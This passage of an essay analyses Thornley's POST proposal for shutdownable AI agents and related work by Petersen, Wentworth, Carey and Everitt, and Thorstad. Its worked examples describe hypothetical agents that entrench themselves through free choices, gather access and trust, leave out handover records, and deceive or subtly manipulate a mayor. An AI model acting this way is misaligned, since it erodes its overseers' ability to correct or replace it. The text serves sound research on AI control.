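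A language model's network gives each possible output a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the output. In a footnote, Thornley considers the worry that this randomness is superficial, since the network itself is deterministic. He answers that his definition still counts it as a lack of preference, and that what matters is whether the agent will give something up to shift the odds. When the agent can entrench itself without giving anything up, the mechanism matters too. Operators can usually turn down the randomness of the draw, and at the lowest setting the model always takes the output with the highest score. A model that picks the entrenching option 60 per cent of the time at the normal setting would then pick it every time. By Thornley's definition it would have gained a preference, although its network had not changed.

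Thornley's training method pushes an agent towards choosing each trajectory-length with equal probability, but only weakly once the probabilities are close. He suggests giving the agent the same choice about ten times, wiping its memory in between, and multiplying its reward by a constant λ for each earlier time it chose the same trajectory-length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and each length earns one point before the discount. Over ten rounds, an agent that tosses a fair coin earns 8.03 points on average, while one that always chooses the same length earns 6.51, a heavy penalty. But an agent that chooses the longer life 60 per cent of the time averages 7.97, less than 1 per cent below the best possible. Training could easily leave a bias of that size in place.

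### A hundred free choices

A small lean can have a large effect because the choices add up. This is easier to see if we measure the chance of shutdown in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that shutdown happens to the chance that it doesn't. A 50 per cent chance has a log-odds of zero, and lowering the log-odds by 0.1 reduces the chance to 47.5 per cent.

Suppose an agent starts with even odds of being shut down and makes 100 choices in which it gives up nothing by delaying shutdown. Each choice can move the log-odds of shutdown by 0.1. The final odds depend on how often the agent chooses to delay and on what the other option is.

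| Options in each choice | How often the agent delays | Average change in log-odds | Chance of shutdown after that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or hasten | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Delay or hasten | 60% | −2 | 12% |
| Delay or hasten | 90% | −8 | 0.03% |
| Delay or leave alone | 10% | −1 | 27% |
| Delay or leave alone | 50% | −5 | 0.7% |

The first row is the case Thornley's reply describes. The agent has no tendency to drift either way, so the average stays where it started, though individual agents may become more or less entrenched by luck. The log-odds of shutdown end up with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of such agents finish with a chance of shutdown between 27 and 73 per cent.

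The reader's example belongs in the last row. One sentence makes the user more reluctant to press the button, and the other has no such effect. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin makes the user more reluctant about half the time and never less reluctant. After 100 choices its chance of shutdown is under 1 per cent, though it had no preference in any of them. Even if the agent chooses the sentence with no effect nine times out of ten, its chance of shutdown falls to 27 per cent.

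The number of options matters as well. If the agent picks evenly among three equally good sentences, two that delay shutdown and one that hastens it, the log-odds of shutdown fall by 3.3 on average and its chance drops to about 3 per cent. If the agent instead used fair coin tosses to choose between hastening shutdown and leaving its chance unchanged, that chance would rise above 99 per cent, making the agent easy to switch off but not very useful.

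One sentence will rarely shift anybody's view by as much as 0.1 in log-odds, but many smaller shifts can add up to the same problem. If a fair coin decides between delaying shutdown and leaving its timing alone, 1,000 choices a tenth of that size still lower the log-odds by 5 on average. If the coin decides between delaying and hastening shutdown, the standard deviation is now only 0.3. As the nudges get smaller and more numerous, the result depends less on luck and more on any imbalance in the options.

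These results follow arithmetically from the assumed steps. Whether anything like them happens in practice depends on how much a choice of wording affects a user, whether the effects add up or fade, and whether free ways of delaying shutdown outnumber free ways of hastening it.

There is some reason to expect that the options Neutrality leaves open lean towards delaying shutdown. A sentence that makes a user want to switch the model off will often be a worse sentence, because it is rude, confusing or wrong. If the model's goals include pleasing the user or doing the task well, that sentence works against them, and Neutrality rules it out. Sentences that make the user a little more attached to the model are more likely to be as good as the alternatives, and so to remain available. But a model can also remind its user that another product would do the job as well, or that its last answer may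 contain mistakes, and such remarks needn't make its work worse. Nobody can tell from the definition of POST how common these exceptions are.

### Which agents are still running

Even where the options are balanced, people see a biased sample of the results. Suppose a company runs many agents, and each has made 100 free choices between delaying and hastening its shutdown by tossing a fair coin. The company then shuts down each agent with the probability its choices have produced, which removes half of them. If it repeats this for the remaining agents with the same probabilities, it shuts down 41 per cent of them, then 35 per cent of those left, then 31 per cent.

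Each round removes more of the agents that were easy to remove, but the agents themselves don't change between rounds. Someone who studied only the remaining agents might conclude that they had been trying to stay in service.

This kind of selection has a limited effect if the differences come from luck, because a fresh copy of a lucky agent has the same network but none of the attached users. The effect lasts longer if the agents differ in how likely they are to choose delay. Suppose half of them choose to delay shutdown 60 per cent of the time and the other half choose to hasten it 60 per cent of the time. After one round of shutdowns, about 85 per cent of the survivors are from the first half. If the company copies the survivors to make its next agents, or trains a new model on their conversations, it passes on the tendency to delay without having rewarded it on purpose.

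Users' attachment can protect a model even if the model didn't plan for it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users protested and the company brought it back for paying customers. This one case doesn't show how strongly attachment affects which models companies keep, since they also keep models because they are good or cheap to run.

Changes that people can't easily reverse also make entrenchment more likely. An office that has let its last human speechwriter go can't easily get her back if the model later writes something off-putting. Of the agents that toss a fair coin to choose between delaying and hastening shutdown, about 18 per cent finish the 100 choices with a chance of shutdown of 27 per cent or less, but about 32 per cent reach that level at some point. If users give up their alternatives when an agent reaches it, all of that 32 per cent stay entrenched, including those whose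 later choices would have raised their chance of shutdown again.

### A coin tossed only once

Another reader of the forum post pointed out that Thornley's training method might teach an agent to toss one coin and stick to the result, instead of tossing a new coin for each choice. Suppose that at a certain point in each episode the agent can stop or carry on for ten more steps. It could collect the same reward by choosing at random at the start of the episode and then planning carefully for the length it had picked. The reader imagined a man by the controls who sometimes presses the button at random. He would spoil the agent's plan, so the agent would have an incentive to get rid of him.

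An agent that compared whole plans at the start could satisfy Neutrality and still accept a small loss to get rid of the man. He would sometimes make the agent stop when it had planned to carry on, or carry on when it had planned to stop. Without him, its plan would always suit the actual stopping time, so its work would be better for either stopping time.

If each agent settles all 100 free choices with a single coin toss, the average drift is still zero, but each agent's log-odds of shutdown move up or down by 10. Half of the agents end up with about one chance in 22,000 of being shut down, and the other half are almost certain to be shut down. A test that measured only how often the agents chose each option would find an even split.

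Thornley accepted the point but replied that trainers could spot such an agent by looking at the last layer of its network when it chooses. If one output is much more active than the others, the agent has in effect already decided. He suggested training the network directly to make "Yes" and "No" equally active whenever it is asked about delaying shutdown. That could work for a pop-up with two labelled buttons. It is harder to apply to the persuasive model, whose choice is spread across the wording of ordinary sentences, because trainers would first have to know which wordings make people reluctant to shut it down.

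### Whether the gaps last

All this assumes that the agent still has no preference between short lives and long ones. If it came to prefer long lives even slightly, it would take every free opportunity to delay shutdown, so the preference would show first in its free choices. It would also give up other things to delay shutdown, to a degree that depended on the strength of the preference.

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences tend not to last. They compare an agent with preferential gaps to a committee whose members each have complete preferences, and which changes course only when no member objects. In the shutdown problem, one member cares about how things go if somebody presses the button, and the other about how they go if nobody does. The members can do better by agreeing to arrange for the button to be pressed in situations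 where that is especially good for the first member, and left unpressed where that is especially good for the second.

An example with invented numbers shows how the deal works. There are two equally likely situations. In the first, the agent's work is worth 9 if it stops early and 1 if it stops late. In the second, these values are reversed. An agent that tosses a fair coin in both situations to decide when to stop gets an average of 5 given an early stop and 5 given a late one. If it instead always stops early in the first situation and late in the second, it gets 9 given either stopping time, and its overall chance of stopping early is still one half. An agent that satisfies Neutrality and can settle on a plan before it knows which situation it is in will therefore choose the second plan. It will then predictably cause its own early shutdown in the first situation and prevent it in the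 second.

Wentworth thinks a single agent would commit itself to acting as the committee would, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), he agrees with Thornley that the behaviour people want from a shutdownable agent requires incomplete preferences, at least if its preferences are inferred from its choices, but they disagree about whether a capable agent would keep such preferences.

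### Petersen's theorems

The argument that agents fill in the gaps in their preferences is that gaps leave them open to exploitation through a losing series of swaps, like the ice cream customer's. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can avoid money pumps and still keep its gaps.

Petersen distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which the agent's preferences require every step towards a loss, from non-forcing ones, in which they only permit it. The customer's preferences, for example, permit him to accept plain mint. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it is safe from both kinds of pump, and proposes a rule to make it so, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may choose any currently acceptable plan that wasn't clearly worse than another currently acceptable plan at an earlier point.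 The customer who holds pistachio has no preference between keeping it and taking plain mint, but plain mint was worse than the mint with chips he started with, so he keeps the pistachio.

The rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences, since it only breaks ties. Petersen shows that the rule works for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It works without that restriction for an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice. A *resolute* agent, which makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, is protected more simply, because it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

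A drawback of this protection is that the customer who refuses plain mint behaves as if he preferred pistachio to it. If enough choices had this effect, an agent could end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. In the 2024 post, Thornley accepts that trammelling happens to some extent, and that an agent facing a wide enough variety of choices would eventually behave like one with complete preferences.

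Petersen is more optimistic. He argues that when the agent knows what choices are coming, it picks a whole plan at the start, and its later behaviour only carries out that plan. He compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anybody can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily.

Petersen proves limits on trammelling for an agent that meets choices it had not thought of. If the new choices lead only to outcomes that were already available, no trammelling occurs. If they bring new outcomes, trammelling can occur, but at least one outcome in each class of comparable outcomes remains untrammelled. For a POST-agent, lives of the same length form such a class. The agent may therefore stop choosing arbitrarily between a good short life and a mediocre long one, but it will still choose arbitrarily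 between the best short life and the best long one.

These theorems give less reassurance about free entrenchment than they seem to. Petersen proves them only for cases without chance, whereas every choice that affects the probability of shutdown involves chance. He suspects that this makes little difference, but has not shown it. The theorems also establish only that the agent's choice between the options is arbitrary in Petersen's sense, meaning that its preferences and past choices permit either one. He says that such an agent might always choose the first, always choose the second, or switch back and forth. Thornley's consolation depends on the agent sometimes choosing each, because an agent that always chose the first would have a preference on Thornley's definition.

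### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth objected to the theorems on similar grounds in a comment under Petersen's post. For the shutdown problem, he cared about what the agent does after it picks a plan, not which plans were permissible at the start. If the agent picks a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stops its operators from changing that, it matters little that it could have picked another plan. He thought Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the first moment.

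Petersen answered that his rule is meant to preserve the gaps, so that the agent doesn't mind shifts of probability between shutdown times, and that the rule alone was never meant to keep an agent shutdownable. Thornley's other conditions then keep the agent from manipulating the button. Petersen added that he had not yet worked out formally how an agent that satisfied all these conditions would behave.

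Thornley replies that trammelling can turn a preferential gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. A POST-agent already prefers not to resist shutdown when resisting would mean giving up something it values, so trammelling gives it no reason to resist. This is a good answer for those cases. But when resisting requires no sacrifice, the agent has no existing preference against it, so the reply doesn't rule out resistance, and neither do the other conditions that Petersen relies on.

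Still, repeated choice seems unlikely to remove the gaps in the agent's preferences the way a money pump would. Thornley points out that a competent agent gives every shutdown time some probability, so it never faces the kind of choice that would fill the gap between a short life and a long one. Neutrality+ strengthens this point. An agent that satisfies it can rank any two lotteries with the same possible lifespans by adding up their payoffs. If the sums are equal, the agent is indifferent, and a small improvement to either lottery would settle the choice. The choices it actually faces therefore contain no gaps for trammelling to fill.

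The committee's deal is a greater worry, because it doesn't require the gaps to close. Another commenter argued that Petersen's agent might be safe from exploitation precisely because it makes such deals. The commenter imagined an agent that arranges to start up again in better conditions, then lets itself be shut down for a while to escape notice. If it refuses such a plan, it passes up a sure gain, and if it accepts, it behaves just like the committee. Petersen disagreed, citing his proof that some choices always remain arbitrary. But the proof doesn't rule out an agent that chooses arbitrarily between the best short life and the best long one, yet still follows the plan in the numerical example, stopping early in one situation and late in the other.

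An agent might also change its preferences deliberately. Agents generally have a reason to protect their preferences, since a future self with different goals would pursue different things. In the 2024 post, Thornley concedes that this gives them no reason to protect their gaps. He tentatively answers that filling a gap would use some resources and would not improve the agent's work given any shutdown time, so an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance wouldn't do it.

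This argument, like the one against resisting shutdown, works only if the agent would have to give something up. If the agent could fill in a gap in its preferences without giving anything up, perhaps while changing itself in some other way, it would have no preference about whether to do so. If it had a 1 per cent chance of doing so on each occasion, the chance that it had done so at least once after a hundred occasions would be 63 per cent. If it acquired a preference for long lives, it would then have a reason to keep that preference.

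## When becoming indispensable serves the agent's goals

When making itself indispensable also improves an agent's work, the agent no longer chooses at random. If an act has a higher conditional payoff at every trajectory-length, a neutral agent always takes it, even if it changes the chance of shutdown.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site for the factory. He calls this accidental resistance. The agent already uses all its resources to make paperclips, so a worse site would mean fewer paperclips however long it runs. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would still build on the same site and leave the button alone, whereas an agent that wanted to survive would go looking for the button.

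He therefore doesn't see the factory as a serious obstacle. He proposes installing several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Backup routes and a shared weakness

Having several shutdown routes works well against factories that block a route by accident. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally blocking each of four routes, and the accidents are independent, the chance that it blocks all four is about one in 160,000.

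Backups are much less useful when a single event can disable them all. Two emergency generators in the same basement fail in the same flood, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Dependence on an agent has the same effect on the ways of shutting it down. Suppose the mayor's office has let its human speechwriter go, and the model now writes the speeches, answers the letters and keeps the diary. The office could press the shutdown button, revoke the model's password, cancel the contract or unplug the server, but each of these would leave that work undone. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the office won't accept that loss, the chance that nobody shuts the model down is at least 10 per cent, however many routes there are.

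Extra ways to shut the model down help more if the people who control them don't depend on it. A security officer who never uses the model may be willing to disconnect it when the mayor isn't. But the officer probably answers to the mayor, and the more of the city's business the model handles, the harder it is to find anyone who would lose nothing from a shutdown.

Physical ways of shutting down an agent may also be less independent of the agent than they look. An agent that needs computing power and administrator rights for its work could end up managing the servers, passwords and backups, some of which people would need to shut it down.

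The factory covers the button only because somebody happened to put the button there. Dependence on an agent isn't a coincidence of this kind, because an agent that does its job better is also harder to give up. An office, for example, loses more by switching off a good speechwriter than a bad one. This dependence is accidental in Thornley's sense, since the agent would do the same work if nobody came to rely on it. But the remedy is based on the assumption that such accidents are improbable, and that assumption doesn't hold for dependence.

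Dependence also weakens Thornley's remedy for recklessness, which is to shut the agent down and retrain it. He thinks this remedy partly avoids a familiar worry in AI safety, that developers must align a powerful system on the first critical try because a misaligned one won't allow a second. Under his proposal, developers only have to get POST right the first time, and can then try as often as they like to make the agent useful.

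Correcting an agent becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on it. If a week without the agent would hurt an office more than the fault the office wants to fix, the office will probably live with the fault. Developers can reduce the disruption by retraining a copy while the old version keeps working, but users still have to accept the new version.

### Resources without survival

Writers on AI risk often argue that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to survive and to gain resources, since both help with most goals. POST is meant to remove the reason to survive, but it doesn't affect the reason to gain resources.

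Suppose a model cares about how many of the mayor's documents it finishes well. Access to the archive saves it time on research. Taking over the diary and the letters gives it more to do and lets it learn more about the mayor. If the staff trust it, it no longer has to wait for approval of each draft. The table uses invented numbers, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Arrangement | Documents in a short life | Documents in a long life | Chance of early shutdown |
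|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| Access to the archive | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Diary and letters as well | 15 | 45 | 20% |
| No approval needed for drafts | 18 | 54 | 10% |

Each arrangement is better than the one above it whether the agent's life is short or long, so a neutral agent reliably prefers the last one. The chances in the final column don't affect this preference.

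An agent that maximised the expected number of documents would have a further reason to want the archive. It would expect to finish 22 documents under the present arrangement and 28.8 with the archive. Of the extra 6.8, 4.4 come from getting more done whether its life is short or long, and 2.4 come from the better chance of a long life. Neutrality removes only the second of these reasons to want the archive.

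Gaining access usually takes some effort. Suppose the model must spend time persuading the staff to trust it with the archive. If it does, it finishes 9 documents instead of 10 if shutdown comes early, and 36 instead of 30 if shutdown comes late. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, because each option is better at one length. Neutrality+ with equal weights favours making the effort, because the two outcomes add up to 45 documents with it and 40 without it. This holds unless a document in a short life counts at least six times as much as one in a long life.

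Thornley introduced Neutrality+ so that his agents could make long-term investments, and winning the staff's trust is one such investment. Trainers could discourage the agent from seeking that trust by giving a very large weight to outcomes where it is shut down early, but the agent would then turn down many harmless investments too.

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who favours training agents directly for corrigibility, describes the resource motive in a more extreme setting. His comment appears in *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, a collection of Thornley's forum exchanges. Harms imagines a paperclip-seeking agent that manipulates people not just because they might turn it off, but "because they are a way to get more paperclips". It burns the biosphere for fuel. Its factories and spacecraft can withstand weapons, partly because the best designs are robust anyway.

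In the same collection, Thornley responds to the worry that agents will usually face choices in which neither option dominates the other, and that almost any way of making those choices would be catastrophic. He agrees that such choices will be common, and says he claims only that Timestep Dominance rules out resisting shutdown. That limit is reasonable, but it means other safeguards would have to deal with agents' pursuit of resources.

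Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on the subject treat several distinct claims as one. Something can help with a wide range of goals without many agents pursuing it, and agents can pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

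The same point applies to a POST-agent, since its conditional payoffs include everything it cares about. If it minded taking power that nobody had given it, an unauthorised route to the archive could have a lower payoff than doing without the archive. Thorstad also found some sign of such scruples in a language model. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its purpose would be to reduce suffering. A refusal in conversation is only weak evidence of what an agent would do, but it counts against assuming that every capable system will pursue its goal by any means.

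Thorstad's argument is much stronger against Harms's example of a burning biosphere than against an indispensable speechwriter. A model that writes speeches in a mayor's office need not do anything comparable to robbing a bank. It can accept access to the archive and the diary, and the staff's trust, when they are offered, much as Thorstad accepts his salary, so an agent that takes only the power it is offered could still become very hard to remove.

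### The price of staying replaceable

Thornley expects resisting shutdown to take time and computing power that an agent could otherwise use for its goals. But keeping an agent replaceable also takes time and computing power.

Suppose the speechwriting model could keep a handover file on what the mayor has promised, where the figures in her speeches came from and which jokes she won't tell, so that another writer could take over in a day. Keeping the file lowers the speech's score by 0.2 whether shutdown comes early (from 4 to 3.8) or late (from 9 to 8.8). It also raises the chance of early shutdown from 60 to 70 per cent, because the office has less to lose by switching the model off.

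Under Neutrality, the model never keeps the file. A model that maximised its expected score wouldn't keep it either, but it would have more reason not to. Keeping the file would lower its expected score by 0.7, with 0.2 from the lost work and 0.5 from the greater chance of an early shutdown. The neutral model disregards the 0.5, but the 0.2 loss is enough reason for it not to keep the file.

The choice changes if the file has some value under the model's goals. If a complete file adds 0.3 to the score at each length, the scores become 4.1 and 9.1, and the model keeps the file every time. If it adds exactly 0.2, keeping the file makes no difference to the score, so the model may or may not do it.

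Sometimes that value will be there without special effort. If the office asks for a handover file and the model cares about doing what the office asks, it has a reason to write one. An agent that can't remember its earlier sessions may also need to keep notes. These could help a successor, although a person might not understand notes written for a model. The problem is harder for records that the agent doesn't need and nobody thinks to request.

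The main benefit of a handover comes after the shutdown, which conflicts with another part of the proposal. Thornley suggests training POST-agents not to care about what happens after they are shut down, so that they have little reason to build successors that resist shutdown. An agent trained this way wouldn't care whether its replacement made a good start. Trainers would have to make it care about completing the file while it is still running, rather than about the good the file would do later.

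Missing records can add up, even if each one may seem trivial. If leaving out the notes for one speech saves the model ten minutes but gives its successor an hour of reconstruction, then after 200 speeches the successor has 200 hours of work to do, or five full working weeks. The office may then keep a mediocre model because replacing it has become too much trouble, even though the model never did anything to the shutdown button or to the people who could press it.

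In his 2024 post, Thornley considers the related problem of repairing a broken shutdown button. He accepts that repairs use up resources and expects that trainers will have to make repairing the button one of the agent's goals, but this training might not work perfectly. In his example, a real repair requires connecting ten crucial wires, but the agent is fully satisfied after connecting nine.

An agent that maximises money has a strong reason to connect only nine of the button's ten wires, since this satisfies its urge to repair the button without making its own shutdown more likely. A POST-agent doesn't have this reason, and Thornley concludes that its goal of repairing the button is likely to generalise better. But he assumes that the fake repair takes as much effort as the real one. Connecting nine wires would normally take less effort than connecting ten, and then a POST-agent would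 stop at nine too. For the same reason, an agent rewarded for handover files that look complete will leave out whatever its trainers don't check, if that saves work.

### Trickery that also pays

Greenblatt's objection to Thornley's 2024 post concerned agents that deceive people, which an agent doesn't do just by skipping its paperwork. He argued that trickery can delay shutdown, and that it will often be a good option even when the time of shutdown is fixed. He thought the problem would disappear if the agent had no preferences beyond those that Timestep Dominance supplies. But such an agent wouldn't make long-term investments, so it wouldn't be very useful.

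Greenblatt's complaint about the word "incidental" seems fair. A lemonade stand sells the same lemonade whether or not there is a button underneath it. But when an agent deceives someone, the same false belief can both benefit the agent and delay its shutdown. Suppose the speechwriting model cares about how highly the mayor rates its drafts, and it conceals that it made up a statistic. Because she thinks the figure is sound, she rates the draft higher and keeps the model, even if the model doesn't care about being kept.

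In response to the worry about manipulation, Thornley says that if one of his agents does manipulate people, it won't use resources to be subtle. Crude manipulation takes fewer resources, so it serves the agent at least as well whenever shutdown happens, and better for some shutdown times. People will notice crude manipulation and can shut the agent down. Thornley counts subtle manipulation as a form of resisting shutdown because the agent would be using extra resources for it.

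The answer works when subtlety does nothing except help the model avoid shutdown. But manipulation often has to go unnoticed to succeed. Suppose the model wants the mayor's private letters, which would improve the speech by one point at either length, and she would refuse an open request. A crude trick takes no time and works one time in five. A subtle one takes time, which lowers the score by 0.3, but works four times in five. These chances are the same whether shutdown comes early or late.

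| Approach | Average score if early | Average score if late |
|---|---|---|
| Do without the letters | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Crude trick | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Subtle trick | 4.5 | 9.5 |

A neutral agent chooses the subtle trick, even if nobody could shut it down for getting caught. If the mayor would probably hand over the letters when asked, asking would be better than either trick. Doing the job well leads to trickery mainly when people would refuse what the agent needs, or would rate it worse if they knew the truth.

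In a later exchange, Thornley argued that, with the time of shutdown held fixed, an agent gains from hiding bad behaviour only if people who saw it would oppose the agent without shutting it down. He thought this unlikely, since people who wanted to oppose an agent that didn't resist shutdown would probably just shut it down. That seems right for an agent that has started building a weapon. But people seem less likely to shut down an agent that has asked for the mayor's letters under a false pretext, since the natural response is to refuse the request and carry on.

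The more an office depends on its model, the more often it will respond mildly to catching the model in a lie. Switching the model off would be expensive, so people will be inclined to refuse the request, check the next few drafts and keep using it. Subtlety improves the agent's work under these conditions. Dependence can therefore make hidden manipulation more rewarding even for an agent with no interest in when it is shut down.

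### Where good service becomes resistance

Thornley distinguishes between avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user and avoiding it by satisfying the user. This distinction works in clear cases. For example, a speechwriter who keeps their job by writing good speeches isn't resisting dismissal. The distinction is harder to apply to an agent that satisfies its users so well that they stop keeping an alternative to it.

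His definitions also give different results for the model that conceals an invented statistic to get a better rating. The definition in the 2024 post covers only deliberate attempts to keep people from pressing the button, so the model isn't resisting. Under the later distinction it may well be, since it keeps its place by manipulating the mayor.

The agent takes over the diary under either definition of resisting shutdown, but the definition changes how the theorem applies. If taking over the diary counts as resisting, then ReSIC is false whenever taking it over is the best available act, and the theorem gives no protection. If it doesn't count, ReSIC may be true and the agent may never resist shutdown in the defined sense, but the office still comes to depend on the agent.

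Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, avoid relying on the agent's goals. In their model, an AI system may first influence whether a human asks it to shut down, and then decides whether to comply. The outcome affects the human's utility, with zero as neutral. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could shape a conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave, or open a new window when the user does want to leave.

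They define three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the system is certain to shut down if the human asks it to.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: the expected utility of shutting the system down is at least zero.

A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system is beneficial, meaning its expected utility for the human is not negative.

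Vigilance protects people's ability to judge when to stop the system. If an obedient model hid its mistakes, the mayor could have a working off switch and not know that she should use it. Vigilant people may request shutdown more often than necessary, but better information about what the system will do lets them stay vigilant with fewer requests.

The third condition, caution, deals with dependence. Carey and Everitt say that a system can be obedient and keep the human vigilant, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the mayor's office had a utility of zero before the model arrived. The speeches have since become so bad that keeping the model gives the office a utility of −2, but the human speechwriter has left, and switching the model off would give it −5. A vigilant mayor correctly keeps the model. The model would obey if she asked it to stop, but she has no reason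 to ask, and the office is worse off than if it had never used the model. The model isn't cautious, because shutdown has a utility below zero.

Carey and Everitt also examine *non-obstruction*, a proposed test of whether people are in control. A system passes if, for each of a range of changes in what people value and how they act on it, letting the system operate is at least as good for them as shutting it down. Obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing this test for every change that doesn't undermine vigilance. But because the test compares operating with shutdown, a system that has made shutdown terrible can pass easily. The model in the mayor's office passes because letting it operate has a value of −2, while shutting it down has a value of −5.

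The two conditions that protect people from more than plain disobedience sort the mayor's cases as follows.

| What happens in the office | Is the mayor vigilant? | Is the model cautious? |
|---|---|---|
| The speeches are good, and the human writer stays on call | Yes | Yes |
| The speeches are good, and the office lets the writer go | Yes | No, if shutdown would leave it worse off than before the model came |
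| The model hides mistakes that should make the mayor switch it off | No | Depends on whether the office has kept an alternative |

The second row describes the hardest case for Thornley's distinction, because the model did nothing but satisfy its users. It makes no difference to caution whether the model suggested letting the writer go or the office thought of it unprompted, because the loss from shutdown counts either way.

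This is useful for finding dependence, but it makes caution a demanding standard for the agent. To meet it, a model might have to do less work, or keep urging the office to retain a writer whom the office no longer wants to pay. The standard can also miss serious dependence, because it uses average utility. If shutdown would leave the office with a utility of 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth, the average is zero and the model counts as cautious, even though the mayor would find it very hard to switch the model off in the tenth case.

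A system that meets all three conditions can still manipulate people about other things. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant human has no reason to ask for shutdown. Their definition therefore does not entirely rule out the resource motive, although caution limits how much dependence may result.

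They also concede that vigilance and caution are hard to build in, because both refer to what people really value. Designers who could specify that exactly could build an agent to pursue it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Thornley chose POST partly to avoid such judgements, but people's dependence on the agent makes them necessary again, because nobody can tell how much a shutdown would harm people without some view of what they need.

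Researchers also disagree about what shutdown involves. Carey and Everitt note that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and say that ideally a system would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. If shutdown means only receiving a particular signal, as Thornley suggests, an agent running the network could stop as soon as the signal arrived and leave a city without power.

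### Dependence that no system sought

People can come to depend on systems that nobody trained to satisfy POST and that have no known goal of becoming indispensable. For example, OpenAI reversed its first withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months, and finally withdrew it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. It explained that some customers had needed more time to move their work to other models, and that some had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

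The protests delayed the retirement but didn't prevent it. OpenAI had newer models to offer, and most people moved to them. The decision also belonged to OpenAI rather than to the people most attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI could operate without the goodwill and perhaps subscriptions it stood to lose. A company that had built its own operations around a single model would find it harder to retire that model.

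People can become dependent through attachment, but also by losing the skills they would need to manage alone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

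The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a lack of training. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would last, or how quickly practice without the AI would reverse it.

If the AI did cause the drop, a centre that switched it off would at first find fewer adenomas than before the AI arrived. By Carey and Everitt's standard, the tool would fail the test of caution if the harm from those missed adenomas took patients below the neutral level. The doctors would also be less able to notice what the tool had missed, which is part of what they need to know to decide whether to keep it.

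## Indirect reasons to entrench: cutbacks, evidence, commitments and other agents

An agent may also have reasons to entrench itself that have little to do with its present work. It may want to protect its budget, for example, and an office too dependent on a model to cut its budget is probably too dependent to switch it off. Thornley considers several indirect reasons to resist shutdown and argues that none is a serious problem. In his view, when ReSIC is false, a POST-agent will resist only by accident or "cheaply and overtly". An agent that uses few resources to resist will probably fail, and one that resists openly gives people the chance to shut it down and retrain it.

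This reasoning applies well to an agent that builds a robot to guard its off switch. It applies less well to an agent that makes people depend on it, because dependence can be easy to create and visible to everyone, yet very hard to undo.

### Protection against cutbacks

POST concerns only when the agent receives the shutdown signal, which is why the rubbish-collecting robot still waits for a gap in the traffic. An office can also hinder its model without sending the signal, by halving the computing budget, withdrawing access to the archive, giving the letters to somebody else or making a person approve every draft.

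Suppose the mayor's model would finish 10 documents in a short life and 30 in a long one, or half as many if the office cut its budget at the start. The chance of a cut is 40 per cent. The model can lower this to 10 per cent by getting the staff to send all their requests through it, so that a cut would inconvenience everyone. This takes time, so it finishes half a document less in a short life and one document less in a long life.

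| Situation | Model's choice | Average documents, short life | Average documents, long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office may cut the budget | Do nothing | 8 | 24 |
| The office may cut the budget | Make the staff rely on it | 9 | 27.5 |
| The budget is safe | Do nothing | 10 | 30 |
| The budget is safe | Make the staff rely on it | 9.5 | 29 |

A neutral agent always makes the effort when the budget is at risk and never when the budget is safe, however much longer the effort would keep it running. It would give up as much as 1.5 documents in a short life and 4.5 in a long one to protect the budget, and this protection also makes the office less willing to shut it down.

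The same distinction limits Thorstad's comparison of these agents to a tax-dodger. Like the driver with the windscreen, the tax-dodger will wish he had kept his money whether or not he goes to jail, but not paying makes jail more likely. Since jail isn't shutdown, a neutral agent in his position would count the time in jail as a loss within a life of the same length, and it would pay the tax if the loss was large enough. It ignores only how its choice affects when it receives the shutdown signal.

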